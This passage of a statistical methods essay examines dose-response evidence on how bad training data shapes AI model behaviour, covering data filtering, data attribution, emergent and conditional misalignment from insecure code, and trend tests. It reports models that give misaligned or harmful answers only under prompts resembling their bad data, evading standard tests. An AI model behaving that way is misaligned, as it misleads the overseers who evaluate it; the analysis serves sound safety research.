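Some of the residual rate depends on the text encoder, the component that converts the prompt into numbers for the image model. The researchers tried SafeCLIP, a version of the widely used encoder CLIP that its developers had retrained to remove unsafe concepts:

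| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs at 0% | Unsafe outputs at 1.2% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Gemma (the default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Friedrich and colleagues report that SafeCLIP lowers the residual rate by 42%, from 16.6% to 9.6%, but that comparison also includes a change in the type of encoder. Ordinary CLIP is the better control, and against it the safety retraining lowers the rate by 35%. Between 0% and 1.2% contamination, the rate rose by about 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so a safer encoder moves the curve down without changing its slope much.

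A single run can be misleading about the height of the curve. When the researchers trained five models at 0% and five at 1.2%, average unsafe rates ranged from 14.5% to 19.3% in the 0% arm and from 21.6% to 22.0% in the other. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between these two doses. (The published grid of results has the same numbers in its first row as in its first column, for both arms, which looks like a copying error. The ranges remain separate without either of them.)

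Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had judged to be safe. Unsafe outputs increased in every arm:

| Unsafe share in pretraining | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

After fine-tuning, the gap between the 0% and 9.6% arms (the latter labelled 10% in the paper) shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 points, but the arms stayed in the same order. The 0% model now produced about as many unsafe pictures as the 5% model had before fine-tuning. It is uncertain how much the gap shrank, because the 2.9-point change is smaller than the spread among the five models at 0%. The rise in the 0% arm is better supported, since a shorter round of fine-tuning on a retrained model also added 8.7 points. A developer who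 measured the benefit of filtering straight after pretraining would have overestimated how safe the finished model was.

### Filtering as a test of where knowledge comes from

Filtering has worked better against hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text on certain biological topics from the pretraining data prevents a model from learning about them. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, including a final phase of 50 billion with more specialised and instructive text. They measured the response as accuracy on biology questions, a proxy for knowledge of biological threats.

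They compared an unfiltered model with two filter settings:

| Setting | Documents removed in the main phase | Documents removed in the final phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 0% | 0% |
| Weak filter | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% |

The strong filter removed any document with at least two blocklisted terms. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it ran the flagged documents through a classifier and restored many of them.

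The percentage of documents removed is a crude measure of dose. The two filters were identical for the first 500 billion tokens, so the models differed only in the last eleventh of their training. The percentages also include harmless documents that were removed because they contained the terms. Going from 4.96% to 9.36% nearly doubles the number of documents removed, but probably far less than doubles the amount of hazardous text removed, because the extra documents were classified as acceptable. The experiment is closer to a comparison with and without filtering than to a graded test.

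Both filters substantially reduced hazardous knowledge, and the filtered models performed at chance level when they had to assess each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. This format matters because models can exploit clues in multiple-choice questions. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer gives 46% accuracy, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated abilities, which they measured with tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. This selective loss partly substitutes for a placebo arm, since there is no reason to expect that removing a random 8% of the documents would affect only hazardous biology.

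A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't display it. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, too few to teach a subject from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on text about the removed topics. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning them for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the safeguards they were compared with could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

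The fine-tuning is also a graded intervention, and its dose is the number of steps. The more steps it takes to bring a behaviour back, the less likely it is that the model had the ability all along. However, filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer.

Filtering out toxic text has had less encouraging results. In two earlier studies, models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. One of these studies, by Li and colleagues, found that some toxic data in pretraining can help later. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the other study and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

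O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensities. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a small fraction of documents, so removing those documents removes the model's only source. A propensity, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, doesn't require precise facts, and a model can develop it from ordinary text. They present this as speculation, and the comparison behind it draws on studies that used different filters and models.

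The image experiment gives the idea mixed support. Nudity and sexual content in the outputs closely followed the contamination level, while hate and self-harm did not. This fits the idea, because a model has to learn from pictures what a naked body looks like, while whether a scene is humiliating depends on context. The idea also fits the finding that harmless fine-tuning increased unsafe pictures but did not restore the knowledge of biology. The weapons result fits badly, because weapons are as visually specific as nudity and were the largest category of unsafe training images, yet they accounted for only 0.8 points of the 9.8-point rise.

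### Removing examples or swapping their labels

Filtering by topic requires knowing in advance which data to suspect. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, started from an unwanted behaviour and searched for the training examples that caused it. They studied OLMo 2, whose training data is public. The model had learned to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. On 120 prompts of this type, 7.6% of its responses were harmful.

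The behaviour appeared during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses prompts with two responses each, one labelled as accepted and the other as rejected. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the accepted one. Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations to rank all 378,341 pairs of responses by how closely each pair matched the unwanted change. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

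A ranking like this is only an association, so Xiao and Aranguri tested it by changing the data and repeating the training stage. They either removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, so that the refusal became the accepted response. They also did both to randomly chosen pairs, as placebo arms. These are the percentages of harmful responses:

| Pairs changed | Suspects removed | Random pairs removed | Suspects swapped | Random pairs swapped |
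| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| 12,000 | 3.3% | 8.2% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 30,000 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

Removing suspect pairs from the training data tests whether they contribute to the behaviour. Removing 30,000 of them cut harmful responses by 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs made little difference. The suspect pairs therefore contribute as a group, and the smaller training set can't explain the fall.

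Removing the first 3,000 pairs lowered the rate by about 0.8 percentage points per thousand, the next 9,000 by 0.2 and the last 18,000 by 0.02. Each further thousand also consisted of pairs ranked less likely to cause the behaviour, so the flattening curve doesn't show that the behaviour has a plateau. When Xiao and Aranguri instead ranked pairs using gradients (which indicate how each example would change the model's parameters), the rate was 3.1% after 12,000 removals and 5.8% after 30,000. Whether the rate rises or falls over that range therefore depends on the ranking method.

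Swapping keeps the number of pairs and their text the same, so it tests the effect of the labels' direction. If a bad pair counts as a dose of +1, removing it makes the dose 0 and swapping it makes the dose −1. If effects simply add up, swapping should lower the rate twice as much as removal does, until the rate approaches zero. With 3,000 or 12,000 pairs, swapping lowered the rate less than removal did. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that a minimum number of correct labels is needed to overcome the noise, but this doesn't explain why swapping did worse, because it gets rid of the same bad labels as removal.

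Swapping 30,000 suspect pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%, the best result in the table, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also reduced them by 35%. Reversing labels at random probably weakens the whole training stage, including the part that taught the unwanted behaviour. Maths scores are consistent with this explanation. The stage had raised them from 53.8% to 72.5%, and random swapping lowered them to 68.5%. Removing the suspect pairs did not hurt maths scores.

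Which method works better therefore depends on the comparison. Removing 30,000 suspects gave a rate 3.8 points lower than removing random pairs, and swapping them gave a rate 3.3 points lower than swapping random pairs. In relative terms, swapping still did better, reducing the rate by 67% against its placebo, compared with 57% for removal. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the three random-removal runs differed by up to 1.5 points, so neither ordering is reliable.

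A third intervention removed data by source. Twenty language models had written the responses in the training data, and removing every pair that included a response from the four most suspect models reduced harmful responses by about 85%. If the twenty had contributed equally, this would remove more than a third of all the pairs, a much larger dose than 30,000 pairs. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the web version of the study, adds that each ranking method picked a different set of four models. Removing any one of those sets still cut harmful responses by more than half, so it is hard to attribute the harm to any particular four.

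## Monotonicity in averages and in single questions

When Xiao and Aranguri used a gradient-based ranking to remove suspect training pairs, harmful responses were more common after 30,000 removals than after 12,000. If that rise was not due to chance, the dose-response curve was not monotonic. But each point on the curve is an average over 120 prompts, and an average can keep moving in one direction even when the results for some prompts move in the other.

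### What it means for a response to rise with the dose

The average curve m(d) is weakly increasing if m(d) ≤ m(d′) for every pair of doses with d < d′, and strictly increasing if m(d) < m(d′) for every such pair. A curve with a threshold or a plateau can be weakly but not strictly increasing. An entirely flat curve is both weakly increasing and weakly decreasing, so a researcher who reports only that a curve is monotonic has not reported an effect.

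In 1997 the economist Charles Manski introduced a stronger condition, monotone treatment response, which applies to every unit instead of the average. If Y_i(d) is the response of unit i at dose d, the condition requires

Y_i(d) ≤ Y_i(d′) for every unit i whenever d < d′.

*Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) allows exceptions only with probability zero. *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects for Generalizability* (2016) gives the example of wages: nobody's wage would fall if they had more years of schooling. With only two doses, the condition becomes Y_i(1) ≥ Y_i(0), which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes as the belief that a treatment harms no unit. (This assumes that higher outcomes are better. If the response is a rate of harmful answers, the condition means that a higher dose never makes any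 unit safer.)

If no unit's response falls, the average can't fall either, but a rising average is compatible with falls in some units.

Economists usually have to assume monotone treatment response because they see each person at only one level of schooling. Under this assumption, someone who earns £30,000 after 12 years of schooling would earn at least that after 16. As *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, the limits on the average wage at 16 years can then use data on everyone, not only on people who had 16 years. The assumption also rules out harm in advance, so a researcher who makes it can't present the absence of harm as a finding.

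With language models, researchers can test the condition for some units. They can't test it for single runs, which have only one dose each, but they can put the same question to models trained at every dose. Let p_q(d) be the rate of harmful answers to question q at dose d. With Q questions, the average curve is

m(d) = (1/Q) Σ_q p_q(d),

and researchers can plot every p_q(d) separately.

### A rising average with a question that reverses

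Suppose a test has two questions, and these are the rates of harmful answers at three doses:

| | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question A | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Question B | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 0% | 25% | 35% |

The average rises with each increase in dose, but question A falls by 30 points between the medium and high doses. Question B rises by 50 over the same step, so the average rises by 10.

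The shape of the average curve depends on the mix of questions. If a share w of the questions behave like A and the rest behave like B, the average is 10 + 30w at the medium dose and 60 − 50w at the high dose. The curve keeps rising only if w is below 0.625. With two questions like A and one like B, the averages for the same models are 0%, 30% and 26.7%, so the curve rises and then falls. Researchers therefore need to choose the questions before they see the results, since dropping an inconvenient one can create or remove a reversal.

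The table supports the claim that more bad data makes these models more harmful on average on this test, but it contradicts the claim that more bad data makes every answer more likely to be harmful. Question A's reversal is evidence against any theory in which bad data pushes all answers in the same direction. It is not evidence that the data has no effect, because Question A's rate changed at both steps.

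Averaging can also hide the shape of a response. If ten questions have rates that each jump from 0% to 40% at a different dose, the first at 10% bad data, the second at 20% and so on, the average climbs in even steps of 4 points, although no single question responds gradually. A steadily rising average is therefore weak evidence that each bad example shifts the model slightly. The average would rise in the same way if the model switched abruptly to a different character at different doses for different questions.

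### Thresholds, plateaus and the Emax curve

Pharmacologists often describe a graded response with the Emax curve:

E(d) = E0 + Emax · d^h / (ED50^h + d^h).

E0 is the response at zero dose, Emax is the largest change the intervention can produce, and ED50 is the dose that produces half of that change. The exponent h controls how steep the curve is. (Pharmacologists call it the Hill coefficient, after the physiologist Archibald Hill, not Austin Bradford Hill.)

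Take E0 = 0%, Emax = 40 points and ED50 = 50% bad data:

| Dose | Response if h = 1 | Response if h = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.7% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 100% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

The formula for the steeper curve contains no threshold, and the response is above zero at every positive dose. The apparent threshold above 10% depends partly on how many answers researchers collect. At the 10% dose, they should expect an average of about 0.5 harmful answers in 800, so they would probably see none, but they should expect about 50 in 80,000.

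The curve approaches a plateau at E0 + Emax, here 40%, without reaching it. When the dose is a share of the data, it can't exceed 100%, and at that dose the shallower curve has risen only two thirds of the way from E0 to the plateau. A researcher who took the response at the top dose as the maximum would estimate it at 26.7% instead of 40%.

An Emax curve can't reverse direction. If Emax is positive, the curve rises at every dose above zero, so fitting one assumes monotonicity. An Emax curve fitted to question A would miss the fall at the high dose. Describing a reversal takes at least two opposing processes, such as one Emax curve minus another with a higher ED50. For example, bad data might make a model more willing to give harmful answers at moderate doses, but so incoherent at high doses that the judge stops counting its answers as harmful.

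### A flat curve under ordinary questions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the same models produced a flat curve or a rising one, depending on the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of bad and benign data. The bad data came from the original experiment on emergent misalignment and consisted of coding tasks in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The benign data consisted of ordinary requests for help, with answers written by GPT-4.1.

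Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%. They trained three models with different seeds at most doses and six at 20%, 50% and 90%. They asked every model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly and what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each.

The standard test had no additional instructions. A second version added a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's question) telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This prompt resembles the coding data but has nothing to do with harm.

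| Test | GPT-4o, misaligned answers | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, all mixtures up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Coding prompt, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Under the coding prompt, the average rate of misaligned answers increased monotonically with the share of insecure code. The prompt alone can't explain this, since GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under it. Other reminders of code also raised the rate, though a note that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it less than code templates did.

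This pattern fits the idea suggested above for images and backdoors, that what matters is the share of bad examples among the training data that resembles the prompt. The standard questions resemble the chat data, which was all benign, while the coding prompt resembles the code, which was all insecure. The idea therefore predicts almost no misalignment on the standard test as long as some chat data remains, and a high rate under the coding prompt even at low doses. It also predicts a jump on the standard test at 100% insecure code, when no chat data is left. In the original experiment, which used only insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time without any reminder of code. The idea doesn't explain why GPT-4.1's rate under the coding prompt rose by a further 12 points between 20% and 90% insecure code.

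Dubiński and colleagues separated the two kinds of data less sharply in an experiment with recipes. They fine-tuned both models on 6,000 recipes, in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The main text reports zero misalignment on all the ordinary questions at every dose, but the appendix describes noticeable misalignment in GPT-4.1 on several of them with only 10% poisonous recipes. The benign data therefore did not fully confine the behaviour to fish and the sea in that model.

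### Questions that reverse

Under the coding prompt, misalignment rose monotonically with dose only when averaged over the eight questions. Some questions showed the same pattern individually. On others, misalignment was absent up to a certain dose and then rose suddenly, or it peaked at a middle dose and then declined. One of the questions that peaked and declined was a request for the model to name a single wish for the user to fulfil at any cost.

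Dubiński and colleagues argue that these reversals are not noise because the 95% confidence intervals at the peak and the trough do not overlap, even with only six models at each of the three doses they checked most closely. This is fairly good evidence that the reversals on individual questions are real, but choosing the highest and lowest points after seeing the curve makes it easier to find a gap by chance.

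The reversals could also come from scoring. In several of their experiments, Dubiński and colleagues exclude incoherent answers and answers that contain code. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are misaligned at a medium dose and none are excluded. At a high dose, 60 answers are excluded because they contain code, and 8 of the other 40 are misaligned. The reported rate falls from 30% to 20%, but some of the excluded answers may also have been misaligned. Plotting the number of excluded answers at each dose would help distinguish this from a real reversal.

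### Benign training afterwards

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign examples. The number of benign examples is the dose, and misalignment should fall as the dose rises. On the standard test, misalignment fell almost to zero after 10,000 examples. With the coding prompt, it also fell substantially, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate without the prompt.

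That ratio is based on very few answers. Three models gave 800 answers each, so 0.41% of the 2,400 is about ten answers, and a tenth of that is about one. But the misaligned answers were concentrated in a few questions. One GPT-4o model that looked safe on the standard test was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions under the coding prompt. The researchers saw the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a different source of benign data.

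Benign examples seem to work much better when they come last. A mixture with four benign examples for every insecure one left GPT-4o with a misalignment rate of 22.3% under the coding prompt, compared with 0.41% after separate benign training. The amount of benign data may also have contributed to this difference. Even so, the large fall under the coding prompt means later training removed most of the misalignment rather than just hiding it from the standard test.

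### When a flat curve describes the test

A response depends on both the dose and the prompt, so a flat curve from a test with fixed questions is evidence only about those questions. If 2,400 independent answers to the standard questions included no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful answers to those questions would probably be below about 0.13%. This limit would not apply to the same questions asked with a coding prompt.

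Researchers often check that a test works by trying it on a model that should fail. The standard questions would have passed this check because they detect misalignment in models trained only on insecure code, even though they detect almost nothing at a dose of 90%. A better check would be to ask every model, at every dose, some questions that resemble the bad data.

Developers can do this only if they know what the bad data looks like. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed bad security advice into DeepSeek-V3.1's training data, the phrase that brought out the misalignment was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which few developers would guess. Developers with access to a model's activations could also look for changes at doses where the answers still seem normal, but such changes would not establish that any prompt would make the model behave badly.

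### Incorrect data at 10–25%

In the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, the tables contradict the abstract's claim that 10–25% incorrect data badly damages performance. These are the results for code and for law, where the incorrect examples contained obvious errors:

| Incorrect share | Code: poor or dangerous answers | Law: poor or dangerous answers | Code: "evil" answers to general questions | Law: "evil" answers to general questions |
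| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 41% | 0% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 90% | 0% | 29.7% |

Without fine-tuning, 4% of GPT-4o's coding answers and none of its legal answers were poor or dangerous, so 10–25% incorrect data made almost no difference. The answers deteriorated steeply at 75–90% incorrect data. The results section describes a sharp improvement between 10% and 25% *correct* data, which is the same range, so the two percentages may have been swapped in the abstract.

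These results still differ from the coding-prompt results, where a fifth of the data was enough to produce frequent misalignment. The training data probably explains part of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers to the same kind of question, so correct legal advice directly counteracted incorrect legal advice. The experiments that mixed chat data with insecure code included no examples of secure coding.

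The measurements differ as well. Poor answers to legal questions are the behaviour the model was trained on, while "evil" answers to general questions require that behaviour to spread, which took a higher dose. Ouyang and colleagues also ran all their evaluations at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most likely next token, so each question gives essentially one answer. If a model would answer a question harmfully 20% of the time, sampling 100 answers will reveal this, but the one answer given at temperature 0 will probably be harmless. A test at temperature 0 can therefore miss harmful answers until they become the most likely ones, which makes thresholds look sharper.

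For code, the rate of "evil" answers was zero at every dose. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that coding practice may have too little in common with human social behaviour to affect it. Given the results under the coding prompt, another possible explanation is that general questions don't reveal the effect without a reminder of code. The doses may also have been too low, since the highest was 90%, just below the point at which insecure code alone produces misalignment on ordinary questions.

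The same tables contain a case in which the dose determines which type of error looks worse:

| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% |

In both subjects, obvious errors led to more "evil" answers than subtle errors at the 75% dose, but to fewer at 90%. Testing only one of these doses would have suggested a clear ranking that the other dose contradicts.

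Two mistakes in the appendix could mislead anyone who replots the data. The table of "evil" answers for health repeats the finance figures. In the table of performance on finance questions, the alignment column for obvious errors rises from 16% to 43% to 90% as the share of correct data rises to half, then drops to 0% at 75% and 90% correct. Those zeros are mistakes rather than a real reversal, because the counts beside them include no poor or dangerous answers.

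### More toxic training data, less toxic models

Li and colleagues pretrained small models with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, and their results may contain a real reversal. Without steering, the models' outputs became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 20%. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, toxicity fell as the share rose to 10% and then increased again, although it stayed below that of the steered model with no 4chan text.

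The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups:

| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Li and colleagues argue that a model which has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so a steering direction can target it more precisely. The toxicity remaining after steering is T(d) · (1 − r(d)), where d is the dose of toxic text, T(d) is the toxicity before steering and r(d) is the fraction that steering removes. Weak steering removed 12% of the toxicity in the model trained with no 4chan text and 67% in the model trained with 10%. Once r(d) stops rising, further increases in T(d) push the remaining toxicity back up, which would produce the U-shaped curve they found.

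The fall is better supported than the rebound. After direct preference optimisation, the ToxiGen scores at 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% 4chan text were 38.9, 33.9, 27.5, 26.9 and 29.3. The first three doses lowered the score by more than 11 points, and the last increase, to 20%, raised it by about 2.5. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the scores varied by less than 2 points across all doses, and the rebound was 0.8. With two training runs per dose, a rebound of that size could easily be chance. The best dose also depends on the prompts. After direct preference optimisation, it was 15% on ToxiGen but 10% on another set of toxic prompts.

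More 4chan text made the models more toxic before treatment and, up to a point, less toxic after it. Anyone making a causal claim about toxic training data therefore has to specify when in a model's development the toxicity was measured.

### Opposite slopes in two languages

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) reports an intervention that had opposite effects in English and Japanese. In each simulation, a language model played ten characters living in a residential facility, where an authority figure increasingly pressured them to accept sexual coercion. The dose was the share of characters who received a safety prompt telling them to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people. Fukui ran 15 simulations for each combination of dose and language.

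The response was an index of "collective pathology". It adds standardised scores for internal monologue and sexual content and subtracts one for protective speech, so a higher value is supposed to be worse:

| Characters with the safety prompt | English | Japanese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | +1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | +0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | +0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | +1.00 |

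Both columns are monotonic, but in opposite directions. Averaging the two languages would give index values of +0.37, −0.01, +0.15, −0.07 and −0.11, a small and irregular decline that represents neither language. Fukui's description of the standardisation, taken literally, would make every average in the table zero, so the scale of the numbers is unclear and only the direction within each column is safe to interpret.

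The English result is much stronger. The difference between 0% and 100% was 1.84 standard deviations in English and 0.77 in Japanese (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.92). In the abstract, all four studies are described as preregistered, but according to the methods section this one was exploratory and the reversal was unexpected. In a later study, the English effect appeared in all three model families tested, while the Japanese effect depended on the model.

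Fukui attributes this to the form of protective speech in Japanese, which mostly appealed to group harmony and did not confront the coercion. About 89% of protective utterances in Japanese made such appeals, compared with 41% in English. The Japanese figure was almost identical with no safety prompts and with ten, so the prompts did not cause this pattern, though they may have amplified its effects.

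The safety prompt was in English even in the Japanese simulations, so a higher dose there meant more characters with instructions in a different language from the conversation. This mismatch may have contributed to the reversal. A Japanese version of the prompt would test this, as would an English prompt of the same length about something unrelated to safety.

The index also has the same weakness as an average over questions, because its parts can move in opposite directions. In Japanese, characters with the safety prompt produced more protective speech, which lowers the index. The index rose anyway, so monologue and sexual content together must have increased by more. But Fukui detected sexual content with keywords, so a character who named a sexual demand to refuse it could have raised the score. The refusal rate in Japanese at the point where the authority figure enforced silence did move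 in the intended direction, rising from 52% without safety prompts to 74% when every character had one.

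## Statistical tests for a trend across doses

Even if a dose has no effect, the response will sometimes rise from one dose to the next by chance. Suppose researchers train one model at each of five doses, which they score from 0 to 4, and collect 200 answers from each model:

| Dose score | Answers | Bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 4 |
| 1 | 200 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 12 |
| 3 | 200 | 16 |
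| 4 | 200 | 22 |

This analysis assumes for now that the 1,000 answers are independent. When the doses are compared two at a time, no two neighbouring doses differ convincingly. The clearest step, from 6 bad answers to 12, is only 1.4 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Five doses also make ten possible pairs, and testing all ten requires a threshold of about 2.8 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5%. Only two pairs pass that threshold (dose 0 against dose 4, and dose 1 against dose 4).

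These comparisons ignore the order of the doses. So does the standard chi-squared test of whether all five rates are equal, which gives a p-value of 0.0007. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the dose has no effect.) The p-value would be the same if the counts were shuffled into the order 22, 4, 12, 6 and 16, which doesn't look like a dose-response relationship. A trend test uses all the data to test the single prediction that bad answers become more common as the dose rises. Its p-value for the counts in the table is 0.000015, about 50 times smaller than the chi-squared test's, and it detects no trend in the shuffled counts.

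### Three ways to test for a trend

The Cochran-Armitage test suits yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an answer is bad. Let s_i be the score of dose i, x_i the number of bad answers among the n_i answers at that dose, and p̄ the share of bad answers overall. The test statistic is

T = Σ s_i (x_i − n_i p̄).

Here p̄ is 60/1,000 = 0.06, so each model should give about 12 bad answers if the dose makes no difference. The actual counts differ from 12 by −8, −6, 0, 4 and 10, which gives

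T = 0(−8) + 1(−6) + 2(0) + 3(4) + 4(10) = 46.

If the dose has no effect, T has a mean of zero and, with N answers in total, a variance of

p̄(1 − p̄) [Σ n_i s_i² − (Σ n_i s_i)² / N] = 0.0564 × (6,000 − 4,000) = 112.8.

Dividing T by its standard deviation gives z = 46/√112.8 ≈ 4.33.

The test assumes that the answers are independent and that the scores represent the spacing of the doses. The choice of scores often matters little. If the five doses were 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% bad data, using those percentages as scores would give z = 4.25. The choice matters more when the curve is far from a straight line. With 4, 14, 14, 14 and 14 bad answers, z is only 1.88, but comparing the zero dose with the other four combined gives 2.66. Researchers who expect a plateau should choose a suitable test in advance, because trying several and reporting the strongest result can produce false trends.

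The Jonckheere-Terpstra test needs only the order of the doses, not scores for them. It compares every pair of observations from different doses and counts how often the one with the higher dose also has the higher response, with ties counting as half. The fifteen-run experiment described earlier has 90 such pairs. The run with the higher dose gave more harmful answers in 85 of them and tied in 4, so the total is 87. If the dose had no effect, the total would average 45, and z is about 4.3. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that all arms have the same distribution if the dose has no effect. Because it uses only the order of the responses, a rise from 2% to 3% counts as much as a rise from 2% to 30%.

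Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. If the counts had been 4, 12, 6, 16 and 22, it would replace the 12 and the 6 with their average, giving 4, 9, 9, 16 and 22. Researchers can then measure how much better this curve fits than a flat line. The method works well with thresholds and plateaus because it assumes only the curve's direction. But the fitted curve usually rises even when the data are pure noise, so the comparison needs its own reference distribution. Researchers can get one by shuffling the doses among the runs many times and refitting the curve each time.

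None of these tests can establish that a curve is monotonic. Isotonic regression assumes it, and the other two can give a significant result despite a reversal. If the last two counts in the table had been 22 and 16 instead of 16 and 22, the Cochran-Armitage z would still be 3.77. (A trend in the average can also hide reversals in single questions.)

### Two hundred answers from one run

The answers in the table are not really independent, because chance variation in a training run can affect all 200 of its answers. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is the correlation between two answers from the same run. With m answers per run, the correlation multiplies the variance of T by the design effect:

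1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 200 answers and a correlation of 0.03, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.03 = 6.97. The 1,000 answers then give about as much information as 143 independent ones, and z falls to 4.33/√6.97 ≈ 1.64.

| Correlation within a run | Design effect | z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4.33 |
| 0.01 | 2.99 | 2.50 |
| 0.03 | 6.97 | 1.64 |
| 0.10 | 20.9 | 0.95 |

At an average rate of 6%, even a correlation of 0.03 means that the underlying rates of models trained at the same dose have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. That is nearly half the difference in rates between the lowest and highest doses in the table.

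Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation by treating each run as one observation. If the dose has no effect and the runs differ only in their seeds, every order of the five results is equally likely. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so the chance that the result rises with every increase in dose is 1/120, or 0.8%.

The three tests give very different probabilities for the same five models. For a rise in the predicted direction, z = 4.33 corresponds to about 1 in 130,000 and z = 1.64 to about 1 in 20. The first test treats every answer as separate evidence, while the second compares the size of the rise with an assumed amount of variation between runs. The third probability, 1/120, requires no assumption about that variation, but it does not depend on the size of the rise, so it would be the same if the five models gave 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 bad answers.

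The assumed correlation of 0.03 may well be too high for these data. At that correlation, we would expect single runs to stray from a straight line by about 4 points, but all five rates lie within 0.7 points of one. With only one run per dose, though, the researchers can't separate variation between runs from bends in the true curve. They need several runs at the same dose to measure that variation.

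Adding runs strengthens a trend test more than collecting extra answers from each model. If the researchers collected 2,000 answers from each of the five models and found the same rates, z would rise only from 1.64 to 1.75, because they would be measuring the same five models more precisely. With three runs per dose, 200 answers per run and the same average rates, z would be 2.84. Extra runs also strengthen the test based on order. With two runs at each of five doses, the chance that every run gives more bad answers than every run at a lower dose is 1 in 113,400 if dose has no effect.

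### A trend in every cell, but not in every series

When the dose is part of the prompt, researchers can give every dose to every model. Cacioli (2026) did this in *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, using small models trained on transcripts of adults talking to children. Young children tend to assume that an object has only one name, so they take an unfamiliar word to refer to an unfamiliar object. Cacioli tested whether language models learn a similar tendency from text alone.

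The prompts introduced two familiar objects, such as a ball and a cup, then named one of them between zero and three times ("that is a ball") before ending with "this is a". The dose was the number of repetitions, and the response was how strongly the model favoured the repeated noun over the other one, measured as a difference in log probability. A model with the children's tendency should favour the repeated noun less, because that name already belongs to an object, but the models favoured it more.

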